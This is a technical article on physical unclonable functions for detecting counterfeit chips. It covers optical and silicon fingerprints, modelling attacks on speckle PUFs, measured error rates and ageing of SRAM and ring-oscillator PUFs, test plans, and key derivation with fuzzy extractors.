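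A million patterns are too few to identify a chip by its dot alone, because the industry processes billions of chips a month, according to Liu and colleagues, but they are enough to confirm a serial number. If all patterns are equally likely, a false chip with a copied number has about one chance in a million of carrying the right dot. Makers should measure the actual chance in practice. *Bright and stable anti-counterfeiting devices with independent stochastic processes* (Zhang, Creamer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tag's usable number of patterns can be significantly lower than the theoretical one.

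Other designs put the pattern into the chip. In *Nanoscale Silicon Fingerprints for Counterfeit Prevention in Microchips* (2025), Liu, Farhadi and colleagues etched random structures into silicon, with lines about 8 to 140 nanometres wide, using steps compatible with normal chip production. *Enhancing Co-packaging Optics Enabled Silicon Photonics Security Assurance Hardware Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes filling unused areas of photonic chips, which process light instead of electrical signals, with tiny pillars. The designer chooses the pillars' size and spacing, which determine the colours they reflect. The paper describes the result as strongly resistant to cloning. But because the pattern is designed rather than random, a factory that has the design can print it again. The pattern therefore works like a serial number and, unlike a PUF, does not resist copying by the manufacturer.

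*Authentication through residual attention-based processing of tampered optical responses* (Wilson, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious claim about tampering. The Purdue University team scattered gold nanoparticles on silicon and photographed them through a microscope. Their fingerprint is the list of distances between particles, which turning or shifting the sample doesn't change. The 56 largest particles give 1,540 distances.

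Wilson and colleagues tried to distinguish deliberate tampering from harmless ageing. In their model, heat and abrasion move the particles at random. An attacker tears the surface, which pushes the particles on either side of the tear apart, and then fills the gap with new particles at the original density, so the average distance between particles looks normal again. Their neural network, RAPTOR, uses the particles' sizes to match them between the old and new images, then checks the distances between them for suspicious changes. It classified 97.6% of cases correctly, compared with 91.2% for the best of three conventional distance measures.

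However, the tampering was simulated, and the real particles were on clean pieces of silicon instead of finished packages. The overall accuracy also doesn't give separate rates for false alarms and missed attacks. If both rates were 2.4% and 100 packages in a shipment of 100,000 had been tampered with, RAPTOR would catch about 98 of them but also flag about 2,400 untouched packages. A buyer would need a second test to tell the two groups apart.

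### Learning to predict the speckle

Moving a token precisely is expensive, so researchers looked for an optical PUF without moving parts that could fit into a device. Rührmair and colleagues built a prototype, still laboratory-sized, in which the laser, token and camera stay fixed. A liquid-crystal screen between the laser and the token is divided into 225 blocks, each of which can let light through or stop it. Every pattern of open and closed blocks is a challenge, so there are 2^225 possible challenges. The prototype was very stable, with repeated images differing by an average of 0.80% per pixel.

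It had a serious weakness because, in ordinary materials, the light wave from two open blocks is the sum of the waves from each. The camera records only brightness, the square of the wave's strength, but this loses less information than it seems to. The table shows a made-up example with three blocks and a single pixel.

| Open blocks | Wave at the pixel | Brightness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 |
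| B | −1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| A and B | 2 | 4 |
| A and C | 5 | 25 |
| B and C | 1 | 1 |

An attacker who knows only the right-hand column can predict the brightness with all three blocks open. Adding the brightness of the three pairs and subtracting that of the three single blocks gives 30 − 14 = 16, which is correct because the three waves add up to 4, whose square is 16. The same method works for any number of blocks, because brightness depends only on single blocks and pairs. If b_j is 1 for an open block and 0 for a closed one, the brightness is a weighted sum of the products b_j b_k. With 225 blocks there are 25,425 such weights per pixel, far fewer than the 2^225 possible patterns of open and closed blocks.

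Rührmair and colleagues estimated the weights by linear regression from 53,701 random challenges and their images. On 300 new challenges, the predicted images differed from the real ones by 1.23% on average, not much more than two readings of the same challenge differ from each other. The attack needs the raw images, so a design could keep them from the attacker by filtering them into bits inside a sealed device. This would require extra circuitry, and the protection would depend on the seal holding.

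The other defence is a material that bends light differently when the light is strong, so that the waves no longer simply add up. Albright and colleagues proved that neither measurement noise nor a weak nonlinearity of this kind prevents learning. The number of recorded pairs an attacker needs still grows only polynomially with the size of the device. They left the question open for strongly nonlinear materials.

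Akriotou, Bartsokas and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result for a simple scattering device in *Optimal performance of simple low-cost optical physical unclonable functions*. Under certain lighting conditions and with carefully chosen challenges, a neural network trained on 24,000 challenge-response pairs could not predict the responses. But Rührmair and colleagues used more than twice as many pairs, and a general-purpose network may miss a regularity that a regression based on the physics would find.

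Pappu's original design has held up better. Rührmair and colleagues collected 100,000 images from each of three movable tokens, and their attempts to predict single bits did no better than guessing. They suggest that this is partly because each laser position lights a largely separate region of the token, so one response reveals little about another. (The corresponding attacks on silicon PUFs have a section of their own.)

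### Copies, replayed images and swapped contents

A counterfeiter who wants to fool a buyer's own camera needs a physical copy. The depth of Pappu's token makes this hard, since a copy would need tens of thousands of printed layers with details finer than a thousandth of a millimetre. A flat surface lacks this protection, but Dhanuskodi and colleagues argue that good office-type printers still cannot copy a package texture, because their dots are about as large as its features, around 0.01 mm. However, Pappu and colleagues had already noted in 2002 that tabletop equipment could print much finer flat patterns. The main protection for a cheap chip's surface is that a copy would cost more than the chip sells for.

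Few teams have tried to make such copies themselves. *Optical nano artifact metrics using silicon random nanostructures* (2016) describes a fingerprint formed by microscopic pillars that collapsed at random during rinsing. The researchers measured genuine samples and manufactured five kinds of clone from the measurements. The clones' height statistics differed noticeably from those of the genuine samples, so a first screening could reject them before any detailed comparison. An attacker with a better manufacturing process might make clones that pass that screening.

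If the buyer relies on somebody else's camera, a dishonest seller doesn't need to copy the genuine part's surface and can send an old photograph of it instead. Pappu and colleagues avoided this problem with secret, single-use challenges. A package surface effectively has only one challenge, and anyone who has held the part can photograph the surface. Dhanuskodi and colleagues even store the enrolled features in a public database. The buyer therefore has to photograph the part with equipment it controls.

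With such equipment, a buyer can check an item without contacting the manufacturer. In a scheme by Rührmair and colleagues, the manufacturer signs a few speckle responses and prints them with the signature in a barcode of about 1 square centimetre. The buyer applies the same challenges and compares the results with the printed responses. A program that predicts the speckle does not help an attacker, who would have to produce the light pattern itself.

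A chip's surface can be genuine even if its interior has been changed. Dhanuskodi and colleagues assume that nobody will move a counterfeit die into a genuine package, because this destroys one good chip to make one bad one. This reasoning applies to counterfeiters who want a profit, and they explicitly exclude states that would spend heavily to sabotage a particular system. It also assumes that the donor chip has some value. A scrapped chip has almost none, and its seller doesn't need to open it because its original package still matches the record.

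Surrounding a component with scattering material can protect its interior. When Pappu and colleagues drilled a hole about 0.5 mm wide and 1 mm deep into a token, 46% of the bits in its fingerprint changed, enough to fail the check. They proposed casting whole sensors in such material. *BumpPrint*, presented in 2026, uses ultrasound to examine existing packages and derives a fingerprint from small differences among the solder bumps that connect their parts. Replacing a die would mean making new solder joints, so it should change this fingerprint, though a photograph of the lid would not reveal the replacement.

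If somebody manages to copy a pattern, the owner usually cannot replace it. *Solvent-triggered reconfiguration of optical physical unclonable functions* notes that most optical tags are fixed and proposes one that a solvent rearranges, after which the owner could enrol it again. Electronics factories also clean boards with solvents, so such a tag would need protection from being rearranged by accident.

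### Before and after installation

Optical checks fit best where a factory takes parts from a reel and places them on a board. According to Dhanuskodi and colleagues, a single-head placement machine spends between 0.72 and 2 seconds on each part, and their check takes 0.15 seconds. The labels and storage cost a small fraction of a cent per chip. The machine already holds each part in a known position. This matters because, in measurements by Liu and colleagues, a shift of about 0.02 mm cut the correlation between surface maps to below one half.

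The cost of the reading equipment largely determines which method is affordable. A plastic package needs a cheap camera and steady light, and a laser token needs a precise mount. The gold particles need a microscope, so they are more practical in a laboratory that examines samples than on a loading dock. According to EUIPO, the European Union's intellectual property office, labels based on random wrinkles in a polymer coating also require a special reading device and a reference database.

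The surface may be hidden after installation. Many powerful processors have a metal lid or an exposed die instead of a moulded plastic top, and a heat sink covers either one. An inspector would have to shut the machine down, remove the heat sink and clean off the thermal paste, which might scratch the surface. Dust and protective coatings can also hide the texture on smaller chips. Physics World reports that tags can degrade at high temperatures and that people can rub them off packaging, by accident or on purpose.

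A buyer of moulded chips can photograph them on arrival and reject any that don't match the enrolled images. For a processor under a heat sink, the maker would have to enrol something that remains readable in the finished machine, such as an on-chip fingerprint or a radio-read tag inside the package. An owner who wants both kinds of evidence should read the on-chip fingerprint and photograph the package in the same session, while the surface is still visible, to record that both belong to the same chip.

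## Measuring how stable and distinct the fingerprints are

To qualify a silicon fingerprint, a maker has to show that each chip keeps giving nearly the same bits through heat, cold, an imperfect power supply and years of use. The maker also has to show that different chips give unrelated bits, and this has to hold against an attacker who owns many chips of the same design and knows which bits they tend to share. Researchers have tested both properties on more than a thousand chips, but they aged the chips in different ways and did not all calculate error rates the same way.

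### Four measures, worked on eight bits

The table shows made-up eight-bit fingerprints from four chips of one design.

| Bit position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chip B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chip C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chip D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chips that give 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
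| Min-entropy (bits) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The *within-device distance* is the share of bits that differ between two readings of one chip. If chip A later reads 10110110, its sixth bit has changed, and the distance from the enrolled reading is one in eight, or 12.5%. This is also the bit error rate of the new reading.

The *between-device distance* is the same calculation applied to two different chips. Chips A and B differ in four positions, or 50%. The average over all six pairs is also 50%, which is what random bits would give.

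*Bias* is a tendency toward one value. Of the 32 bits, 18 (56%) are ones, which is a mild bias. The problem is much worse at position 1, where all four chips give a 1. Engineers call this *bit-aliasing*, and the average distance of 50% does not reveal it.

*Min-entropy* measures how hard the bits are to guess. It is −log2(p), where p is the chance that an attacker's single best guess is right. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1, a bit with the same value on three chips in four has 0.42, and position 1 has 0. The eight positions total about 4.7 bits if no position helps predict another.

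Between-device distance is a poor way to detect bias in real fingerprints too. If a share p of all chips gives a 1 at some position, two chips differ there with probability 2p(1−p). For p = 0.6 this is 48%, close to the ideal 50%, but the min-entropy at that position is only 0.74 bits instead of 1.

Testing too few chips makes min-entropy look lower than it is. Even if every bit is perfectly fair, sixteen chips will rarely show exactly eight ones at a given position, and this chance variation alone lowers the estimated average min-entropy from 1 bit per position to 0.75. The error rate also depends on the reference used. A cell that departs from its usual value in 10% of readings has an error rate of 10% when compared with that value, but 18% when compared with a single earlier reading.

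### SRAM in heat and cold

Schrijen and van der Leest, who worked for the PUF vendor Intrinsic-ID, enrolled their seven types of memory at 20 °C and read them again at the limits of the industrial temperature range. The table gives the average share of changed bits at each temperature and the average distance between different memories.

| Memory type | Memories tested | −40 °C | 20 °C | 80 °C | Between devices |
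|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 nm | 10 | 7.8% | 3.8% | 6.6% | 50.0% |
| 90 nm, first type | 34 | 14.8% | 2.9% | 6.5% | 49.7% |
| 90 nm, second type | 34 | 11.8% | 3.5% | 7.7% | 49.6% |
| 130 nm, first type | 40 | 10.3% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 46.7% |
| 130 nm, second type | 40 | 12.0% | 4.8% | 10.5% | 45.1% |
| 150 nm | 8 | 6.7% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 49.9% |
| 180 nm | 8 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 8.4% | 48.6% |

Some memories were much less stable than average. One memory of the second 130 nm type changed 20.5% of its bits at 80 °C, and a designer has to allow for such a part. But 20.5% is still far below the typical distance between two chips, so a verifier could still tell this chip from another.

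The second 130 nm type also shows why a maker should check individual positions. Ones made up 50.1% of its bits, but the distance between devices was only 45.1%. Some positions must therefore favour 1 and others 0, with these biases cancelling out in the overall count. If every position were equally skewed, about 66% of chips would need to have the same value at each position to produce that distance.

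Error rates can also differ between closely related products. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* compared two microcontrollers from one STM32 family, both made in a 90 nm process. It tested 14 boards of each type and averaged 50 readings at 25 °C to get a reference for each board. At 25 °C the average error rates were similar, at 3.9% for the F401RE and 4.2% for the F446RE. At 50 °C they were 5.4% and 7.7%, and the worst F446RE reading had 11.4% wrong bits. A maker that qualified its fingerprint on one model therefore could not assume the same error rate on the other.

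The same work argues that only the temperature difference between enrolment and checking matters. The measurements by Schrijen and van der Leest contradict this. Their coldest and hottest tests were both 60 degrees from the enrolment temperature, but the first 90 nm type had more than twice as many errors in the cold as in the heat, so a maker has to test both ends of the range.

### How memory cells age

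A transistor's threshold voltage slowly rises while the transistor is switched on, an effect called bias temperature instability. In an SRAM cell that keeps its start-up value, the p-type transistor that set that value stays on and weakens. This reduces the mismatch between the two halves of the cell, so noise has more influence on later start-ups. If the cell holds the opposite value, the other p-type transistor weakens instead, and the mismatch grows, making the start-up value more consistent. How a fingerprint ages therefore depends partly on the data stored in the memory.

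The most direct evidence comes from a test that ran at room temperature from February 2017 to February 2019. Sixteen Arduino boards switched on and off every 5.4 seconds and reported 1 kilobyte of start-up values each time, producing about 175 million readings. The average share of bits that differed from a board's first reading rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, a relative increase of 19.3% but only about 39 more differing bits out of 8,192. The average share of bits that differed between boards stayed at 46.8%, so the boards did not become more alike.

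An earlier experiment aged 65 nm chips artificially, with heat and a raised voltage. Their error rate rose from 5.3% to 7.2% over the equivalent of two years, a relative increase of 1.28% a month, compared with 0.74% for the Arduino boards. The researchers who ran the two-year test concluded that accelerated ageing exaggerates the damage. That may be true, but the two experiments used different chips. The Arduino's microcontroller runs at 5 volts and started with half the error rate. A fair comparison would age the same type of chip both naturally and artificially.

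In *PUF for the Commons*, Kietzmann, Schmidt and Wählisch studied damage from real use by reading the memory of 708 sensor nodes in a French research testbed. The nodes had been running other people's experiments since 2012, most of them for 2,500 to 8,000 hours. On average, 50.8% of the start-up values were ones, and the share was slightly higher in the more heavily used half of the nodes. The first 26.5 kilobytes of memory were more skewed than the rest, which is about the amount that typical testbed programs occupy (22 to 28 kilobytes). Programs fill much of their memory with zeros when they start, and a cell that holds a 0 for a long time becomes more likely to start as a 1, which would explain the shift toward ones.

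The effect was small, and a designer can avoid most of it by taking the fingerprint from addresses that programs seldom use. But Kietzmann and colleagues had no readings from 2012, so they could see that the memory had become skewed but not how many bits had flipped since the nodes were new. The two-year test provides that count for 16 boards, though those boards did nothing except switch on and off.

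### Cells that recover and cells that do not

An average also may not show what happens to individual cells. Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs*, followed 832 cells on a custom 65 nm chip. They stored each cell's preferred value and applied 2.5 volts, about twice the normal supply, for 10,000 seconds. Then they switched the power off and retested the cells three times over the next two weeks.

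| Time of measurement | Average bit error rate | Cells with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Before ageing | 0.78% | 44 |
| Right after ageing | 7.93% | 132 |
| 1.5 days later | 5.50% | 95 |
| 5 days later | 5.29% | 98 |
| 14 days later | 5.33% | 95 |

The average error rate rose tenfold but the number of unstable cells only tripled, because a few cells caused most of the errors. Some had switched from always starting as 1 to always starting as 0. Other cells recovered fully within days, and some became unstable again after recovering. Santana-Andreo and colleagues traced these differences to a second kind of damage, which affects transistors that are switched off but still have a high voltage across them. This damage is largely permanent, whereas much of the first kind fades once the power is off. When they simulated only permanent damage of the first kind, every cell's preference weakened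 or stayed the same, but on the real chip some preferences grew stronger.

Because of this recovery, a laboratory that measures chips straight out of the ageing oven will find more errors than one that first leaves them on a shelf for two days, so a test report should include the delay.

A maker can reduce the errors by choosing cells that strongly prefer one value. To find them, Santana-Andreo and colleagues stored a 1 in each cell, briefly lowered the supply voltage and checked whether the 1 was still there. They repeated this at lower and lower voltages, and did the same with a stored 0. A strongly biased cell keeps its preferred value at any voltage but loses the other while the voltage is still relatively high. Of the 832 cells, 223 kept one value throughout and lost the other at 180 millivolts or above, and none of these made an error at any stage of the experiment. However, the team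 set the 180-millivolt limit after seeing which cells had failed, so it needs to be tested on other chips before a maker can rely on it.

Another weakness of accelerated tests is that the conversion from test time to years of normal use depends heavily on the formula. One common formula multiplies the test time by the ratio of the stress voltage to the normal voltage, raised to the 14th power. By that formula, 10,000 seconds at 2.5 volts correspond to about nine years at the chip's normal 1.2 volts. With an exponent of 12, the result is about two years. A claim that a chip "survived ten years" of accelerated ageing therefore means little without the formula and evidence that it suits the chip.

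### Newer transistors

Most of these chips have flat transistors, while newer chips use FinFETs, whose channel stands up like a fin. In *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs*, Masoumian, Maes and colleagues (2025) simulated 400 cells of a 14 nm FinFET memory and measured four real memories on two commercial boards. Four of the researchers worked for Synopsys, which sells SRAM PUFs. The team kept the boards at 75 °C for 18 weeks, which they count as about half a year of normal ageing, and took the readings at 25 °C.

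The error rates started at 4 to 6% and rose by about six percentage points, but stayed below 13%. Masoumian and colleagues put the increase at 1 to 1.2% a month and compared it with the 0.74% from the two-year test. However, the first figure is in percentage points, while the second is a fraction of a 2.5% error rate, or about 0.02 points a month. In percentage points, the error rate of the 14 nm memories rose roughly 50 times as fast as that of the Arduino boards.

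Masoumian and colleagues extrapolate their figure to at least 36% over three years. Read as percentage points, this would leave a chip with more than 40% of its bits wrong, almost as different from its own record as from another chip's. Their simulation gave a much lower figure, with 17.5% of cells needing correction after about three years at 75 °C. In the two-year test, the error rate also rose faster at the start than after the first year. Extending a straight line from six months of data therefore probably overestimates the change, but even the simulated value is far above anything in the Arduino test. Masoumian and colleagues also cite measurements showing that ageing made both 28 nm chips with flat transistors and 16 nm FinFET chips less reliable, with a larger effect on the 16 nm chips.

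When the real boards stored the opposite of each cell's start-up value, their error rate fell by about three points over the same period instead of rising. But the opposite pattern reveals the fingerprint as fully as the original does, so a designer can use this method only in memory that other software cannot read.

### Start-up bits that chips have in common

The 708 sensor nodes are most valuable for measuring bit-aliasing, because few other studies had enough chips to do so. With 100 chips, an unbiased bit position will show 40–60% ones about 95% of the time, so it is hard to distinguish from a biased one. With 708 chips, that range narrows to 46–54%.

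Kietzmann and colleagues found that the bit positions fell into two groups, one in which about 40% of nodes gave a 1 and one in which about 60% did. The pattern repeated in blocks of 32 bits or multiples of 32, which suggests it comes from the layout of the memory. The average distance between nodes was 48%, exactly what 2p(1−p) gives when p is 0.4 or 0.6. The min-entropy was about 0.75 per bit, so a 128-bit key needs at least 171 bits of memory before error correction.

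An attacker could buy a few hundred nodes of the same model, record which positions favour which value and guess each bit of a new node correctly about 60% of the time. That accuracy is too low to reconstruct a long fingerprint, but a designer who assumes one full bit of entropy per cell will overestimate the strength of the key. The 708 nodes came from only four wafers. Kietzmann and colleagues found no significant differences between the wafers, but a later production run or a different factory could have its own pattern.

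### Ring oscillators

In *A Large Scale Characterization of RO-PUF*, Maiti, Casarona and colleagues used eight two-hour sessions to measure 125 FPGA boards borrowed from students. Each board had 512 ring oscillators, and comparing neighbouring oscillators gave 511 bits. Under normal conditions, an average of 0.86% of a board's bits changed between readings, and any two boards differed in 47.31% of their bits on average.

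Some bits are again nearly useless, which the average doesn't show. At one position, 121 of the 125 boards (96.8%) gave a 1, so that bit has a min-entropy of about 0.05. Such positions recurred at regular intervals along two edges of the ring array that are close to the FPGA's memory blocks. Maiti and colleagues suspect uneven power distribution there but did not confirm it. A designer who finds such a pattern can leave those rings out.

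They tested only five boards at other temperatures and supply voltages. Between 35 and 65 °C, 39 to 52 of the 511 bits flipped at least once. When they varied the supply between 0.96 and 1.44 volts (20% either side of the normal level), 128 to 167 bits flipped at least once. The start-up values of SRAM hardly change when the supply voltage changes by 10%, which is a reason to prefer SRAM on a board with a poor power supply. Five boards are enough to reveal this weakness but too few to estimate how many bits would flip on the worst board in a large population.

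In *Large Scale RO PUF Analysis over Slice Type, Evaluation Time and Temperature*, Hesselbarth, Wilde and colleagues placed 6,592 rings on each of 217 newer FPGAs, made in a 28 nm process. Repeated measurements of one ring's frequency varied by about 0.013%, while the rings on one chip differed by about 1%, a comfortable margin for most comparisons. Rings next to the chip's clock wiring ran about 20 MHz slower than the others, and rings in one type of logic block ran about 5 MHz slower than those in another, so a designer should compare only rings that share the same block type and are similarly placed relative to the clock wiring.

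To estimate the effect of temperature, they measured 50 of the boards between 5 and 55 °C. If the frequency gaps between rings and the differences in how they respond to heat both follow normal distributions, the chance that a change in temperature flips a bit is

(1/π) × arctan(ΔT × s / g)

where ΔT is the change in temperature, s is the spread of the rings' temperature effects and g is the spread of their frequencies. For the least stable kind of ring, s was 9.0 kHz per degree and g was 4,882 kHz. This gives an error rate of 3.5% for a change of 60 degrees and 5.8% for 100 degrees.

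Both figures are extrapolations. A 100-degree rise from 25 °C would take the chip to 125 °C, 70 degrees above the highest temperature measured. The formula is also linear in temperature, but Hesselbarth and colleagues saw the frequency rise, level off at around 45 °C and start to fall at 55 °C.

A separate experiment does support the formula within a moderate temperature range, though. Wild and colleagues used the same FPGA model and measured 100 boards from −22 to 44 °C. When they compared pairs of rings, 1.4% of bits differed between two readings at 22 °C, and 3.6% differed between readings at 22 °C and −22 °C. The formula predicts a 2.6% difference from this 44-degree change alone, which fits reasonably well once momentary noise is included.

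The TERO circuit had more errors, at 2.5% and 5.8%. The method of turning frequencies into bits made as much difference as the choice of circuit. Encoding the speed order of 16 rings extracts more bits than comparing pairs, but it roughly doubled the error rate. With the circuit meant to cause interference switched on nearby, 4.6% of the rings' bits were wrong when the team compared pairs, and 22.3% when it encoded the order. TERO's error rates were 5.2% and 11.6%, so under interference it did better than the rings only when the team encoded the order.

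### Comparing types on one chip

Results from different chips do not show which type of fingerprint is best, because the manufacturing process and the test conditions differ too. Katzenbeisser and colleagues avoided this problem by building five types into the same 65 nm design and testing 96 chips, in a comparison presented in 2012 at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware. According to Kietzmann and colleagues, SRAM was more stable under changing conditions than arbiters or flip-flops, a kind of storage cell whose start-up value can also serve as a fingerprint. The min-entropy of SRAM between chips did not change with temperature, so heat makes a fingerprint noisier but no easier to guess. The ranking comes from one manufacturing process and may not hold for newer ones, since the 14 nm memories aged rapidly.

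### DRAM with several rows open

Başer and colleagues used a different measure, the Jaccard index, for their method of opening several DRAM rows at once. The index is the number of positions that stand out in both of two responses, divided by the number that stand out in either. If positions 2, 5 and 9 stand out in one response and 2, 5 and 7 in the other, they share two of four positions, and the index is 50%. Identical responses score 100%.

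The index suits responses in which few positions stand out. If each response marks 1,000 of 65,536 positions, two unrelated responses with an index of 3% would differ in only about 2.9% of their bits. The usual between-device distance would make them look like a near match, although they share few marked positions. For the same reason, an index of 89% would correspond to a bit error rate of about 0.2% in this example, not 11%.

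Opening 32 rows instead of two made repeated responses from the same device steadier, raising their average index from 89.0% to 94.9%. Responses from different devices scored between 2.4 and 4.0%. Preparing 32 rows made a reading take nearly four times as long as with the best earlier method, which stores half-charged values in a single row and was slightly steadier, at 95.6%.

These averages cover only selected rows, because in each region of memory the team kept the group of rows whose bits flipped least. A maker could do the same at enrolment, but an arbitrary group of rows would perform worse. The 112 chips came from 10 memory modules, and the chips in a module together produce one response, so the figures for different devices are based on far fewer than 112 independent samples. Raising the temperature from 50 °C towards 85 °C steadily made the responses less similar to the enrolled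 ones, and Başer and colleagues recommend enrolling each part at several temperatures. They did not report on ageing.

### What a test without failures allows a maker to claim

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. For large n, this rate is about 3/n.

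| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 chips | 45% |
| 16 chips | 17% |
| 50 chips | 5.8% |
| 300 chips | 1.0% |
| 708 chips | 0.4% |
| 180,000 key reconstructions | 1 in 60,000 |
| 3 million key reconstructions | 1 in a million |

Kietzmann and colleagues restarted their nodes about 180,000 times for each error correction setting. With the stronger settings, every key was correct. They report an error rate below 3 in 100 million, which is one divided by the number of correct bits. The 95% limit is three times higher, and it also assumes that bit errors are independent, but a cold morning or a dip in voltage can cause errors in many bits of one key at once. Counting whole keys is safer, and 180,000 are too few to establish the usual target of one failure in a million.

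Repeated readings of the same chips are no substitute for testing more chips. The 175 million readings in the two-year test measure 16 boards very precisely, but if one in ten such boards had a serious defect, there would still be an 18% chance that none of the 16 had it.

The following plan is one reasonable way to qualify a fingerprint for a large product line.

| Question | Parts | Measurements |
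|---|---|---|
| Do chips share bits? | At least 600, from several production lots | Repeated readings at room temperature, with the share of ones calculated for every position |
| Does a chip still match in use? | 300 of these | 100 readings at each combination of lowest, normal and highest temperature and voltage, first with the rest of the chip idle and then with it busy |
| How does the fingerprint age? | 50 in an oven and 50 in normal use | Readings before ageing, immediately after each period of stress and again two weeks later |
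| How often does the finished key fail? | The same 300, including any that did badly | 10,000 reconstructions per chip at the worst combination |

Kietzmann and colleagues take the figure of 600 chips from earlier work, which puts the error in measuring bit-aliasing below 5% at that sample size. Testing 300 chips is enough to claim that fewer than about 1% of parts fail to match, but a maker that wants to promise a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000. The last test involves 3 million reconstructions. It takes less than three hours at each temperature if all 300 chips run in parallel and restart once per second.

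During ageing, half of each group should hold its start-up values, which is the worst case for SRAM, and the other half should run the product's real software. The 50 parts in normal use should stay in service after the product ships, so the maker can compare their damage with the amount predicted from the oven tests. If the maker uses the results to select cells or set a threshold, it should confirm the choice on a separate set of chips.

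The tested parts must also be samples of the actual product. The large studies used student FPGA boards, microcontrollers from 2012 and other cheap or old chips, while the 14 nm measurements cover only four memories. (The section on AI accelerators covers a fingerprint test on Nvidia's H200.) A maker of processors on a newer process can use the methods of these studies, but it has to measure the error rates of its own chips.

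## Enrolling a part and checking it later

A genuine part almost never repeats its enrolled response exactly. If each of 256 bits has a 6% chance of flipping, the chance that none flips is 0.94^256, or about 1 in 7.6 million. A verifier can allow for this by accepting any response close enough to the enrolled one. A cryptographic key, however, must match exactly, because one wrong bit gives a completely different result when the chip encrypts with it. Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, makes the same distinction between recognising a person's fingerprint and deriving a key from it, and describes the key as less tolerant of error.

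### Accepting a close enough match

For a strong PUF, Herder and colleagues describe a server that keeps a secret table of challenge-response pairs recorded at enrolment. To check a part, the server sends a stored challenge and accepts the part if the number of bits that differ from the stored response is within a limit. It then marks the pair as used. The part needs no error-correction circuit, and the server can allow a second attempt with a new challenge.

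Suppose a response has 256 bits, a genuine part flips each bit with a probability of 6%, and two different parts disagree on each bit with a probability of 50%. A genuine part will then have about 15 wrong bits on average and a false one 128. If bits flip independently and a part is accepted with up to t wrong bits, the chance of rejecting a genuine part is the sum of C(256,k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(256−k) over all k above t, where C(256,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 256. The chance of accepting a false part is the sum of C(256,k) / 2^256 over all k up to t. A million parts form about 500 billion pairs, so the last column shows the chance of a false acceptance multiplied by that number.

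| Differing bits allowed | Genuine part rejected | False part accepted | Any two of a million parts confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.65% | 3 in 10^43 | 1.5 in 10^31 |
| 40 | 1 in 90 million | 1.1 in 10^30 | 5.5 in 10^19 |
| 64 | 2 in 10^23 | 2.4 in 10^16 | 1 in 8,000 |

A limit of 40 suits the average change of 6%, but the worst memory that Schrijen and van der Leest measured changed 20.5% of its bits at 80 °C. The server would reject such a part in about 97% of checks with a limit of 40, but in only about 3% with a limit of 64.

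The looser limit is risky if chips share some of their bits. Among the 708 sensor nodes that Kietzmann and colleagues studied, two nodes differed on each bit 48% of the time instead of 50%. That raises the chance of a confusion among a million parts from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 58. An attacker who always guesses the more common value at each position would pass a limit of 64 about once in 3 million attempts.

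A longer response removes most of this conflict. With 512 bits and a limit of 128 differing bits, still 25%, the noisy memory fails about 0.6% of checks, and the chance that two unrelated parts match falls to about 5 in 10^31.

### Keeping the table secret and full

The server needs many pairs because it discards each one after use, so that an eavesdropper cannot replay an old answer. Storing them is easy, since a 64-bit challenge and a 256-bit response take up 40 bytes, and a thousand checks for each of a million parts need only 40 gigabytes. Keeping the table secret is harder, since anyone who copies it can answer every challenge left in it. If the server lets anyone posing as the part request a check, an attacker can also exhaust the supply, because each request uses up a pair even when the answer is wrong. The server can limit the number of requests, but an attacker can then use up the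 allowance and lock out the real owner.

Herder and colleagues suggest refilling the table over a secure connection after the part has passed a check. But a secure connection normally requires encryption, and a strong PUF is appealing because the part can do without it. The owner of a very simple part would have to bring it back to a trusted reader. Some newer protocols avoid the table by storing a compact mathematical model of each PUF, from which the server can calculate any response, so it never runs out. However, a thief who copies the model can imitate the part perfectly.

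### Turning a noisy response into a fixed key

A weak PUF has too few challenges for this procedure, so the chip keeps the response secret and derives a key from it. The standard tool is a *fuzzy extractor*. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2006) defined it in *Fuzzy Extractors* as a method that extracts a nearly uniform random string from a noisy input and returns the same string as long as the input stays close to the original. They intended it for human fingerprints and other noisy secrets.

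Most designs build it from an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) that differ from each other in many positions. A codeword with a few wrong bits is still closer to the original than to any other codeword, so a decoder can repair it. The simplest such code is a repetition code, whose only codewords are all zeros and all ones. The table shows a five-bit example. XOR compares two strings and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

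| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Response at enrolment | 01101 |
| Codeword that the enroller picks at random | 11111 |
| Helper data: response XOR codeword | 10010 |
| Later response, with an error in the third bit | 01001 |
| Later response XOR helper data | 11011 |
| Nearest codeword | 11111 |
| Codeword XOR helper data | 01101 |

The last line is the enrolled response, which the chip has recovered without storing it. The chip then puts the recovered bits from many such groups through a hash function, which scrambles a long input into a short output of fixed length, and uses that output as the key. The helper data can be stored in ordinary memory, even outside the chip.

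From the helper data in this scheme, called the code-offset construction, an outsider can narrow the response to two candidates, 01101 and 10010. The related syndrome construction publishes sums of response bits instead. For a repetition code, these sums show whether each cell agrees with the first one. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2015) show in *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation* that the two constructions reveal the same amount of information when a repetition code protects biased bits.

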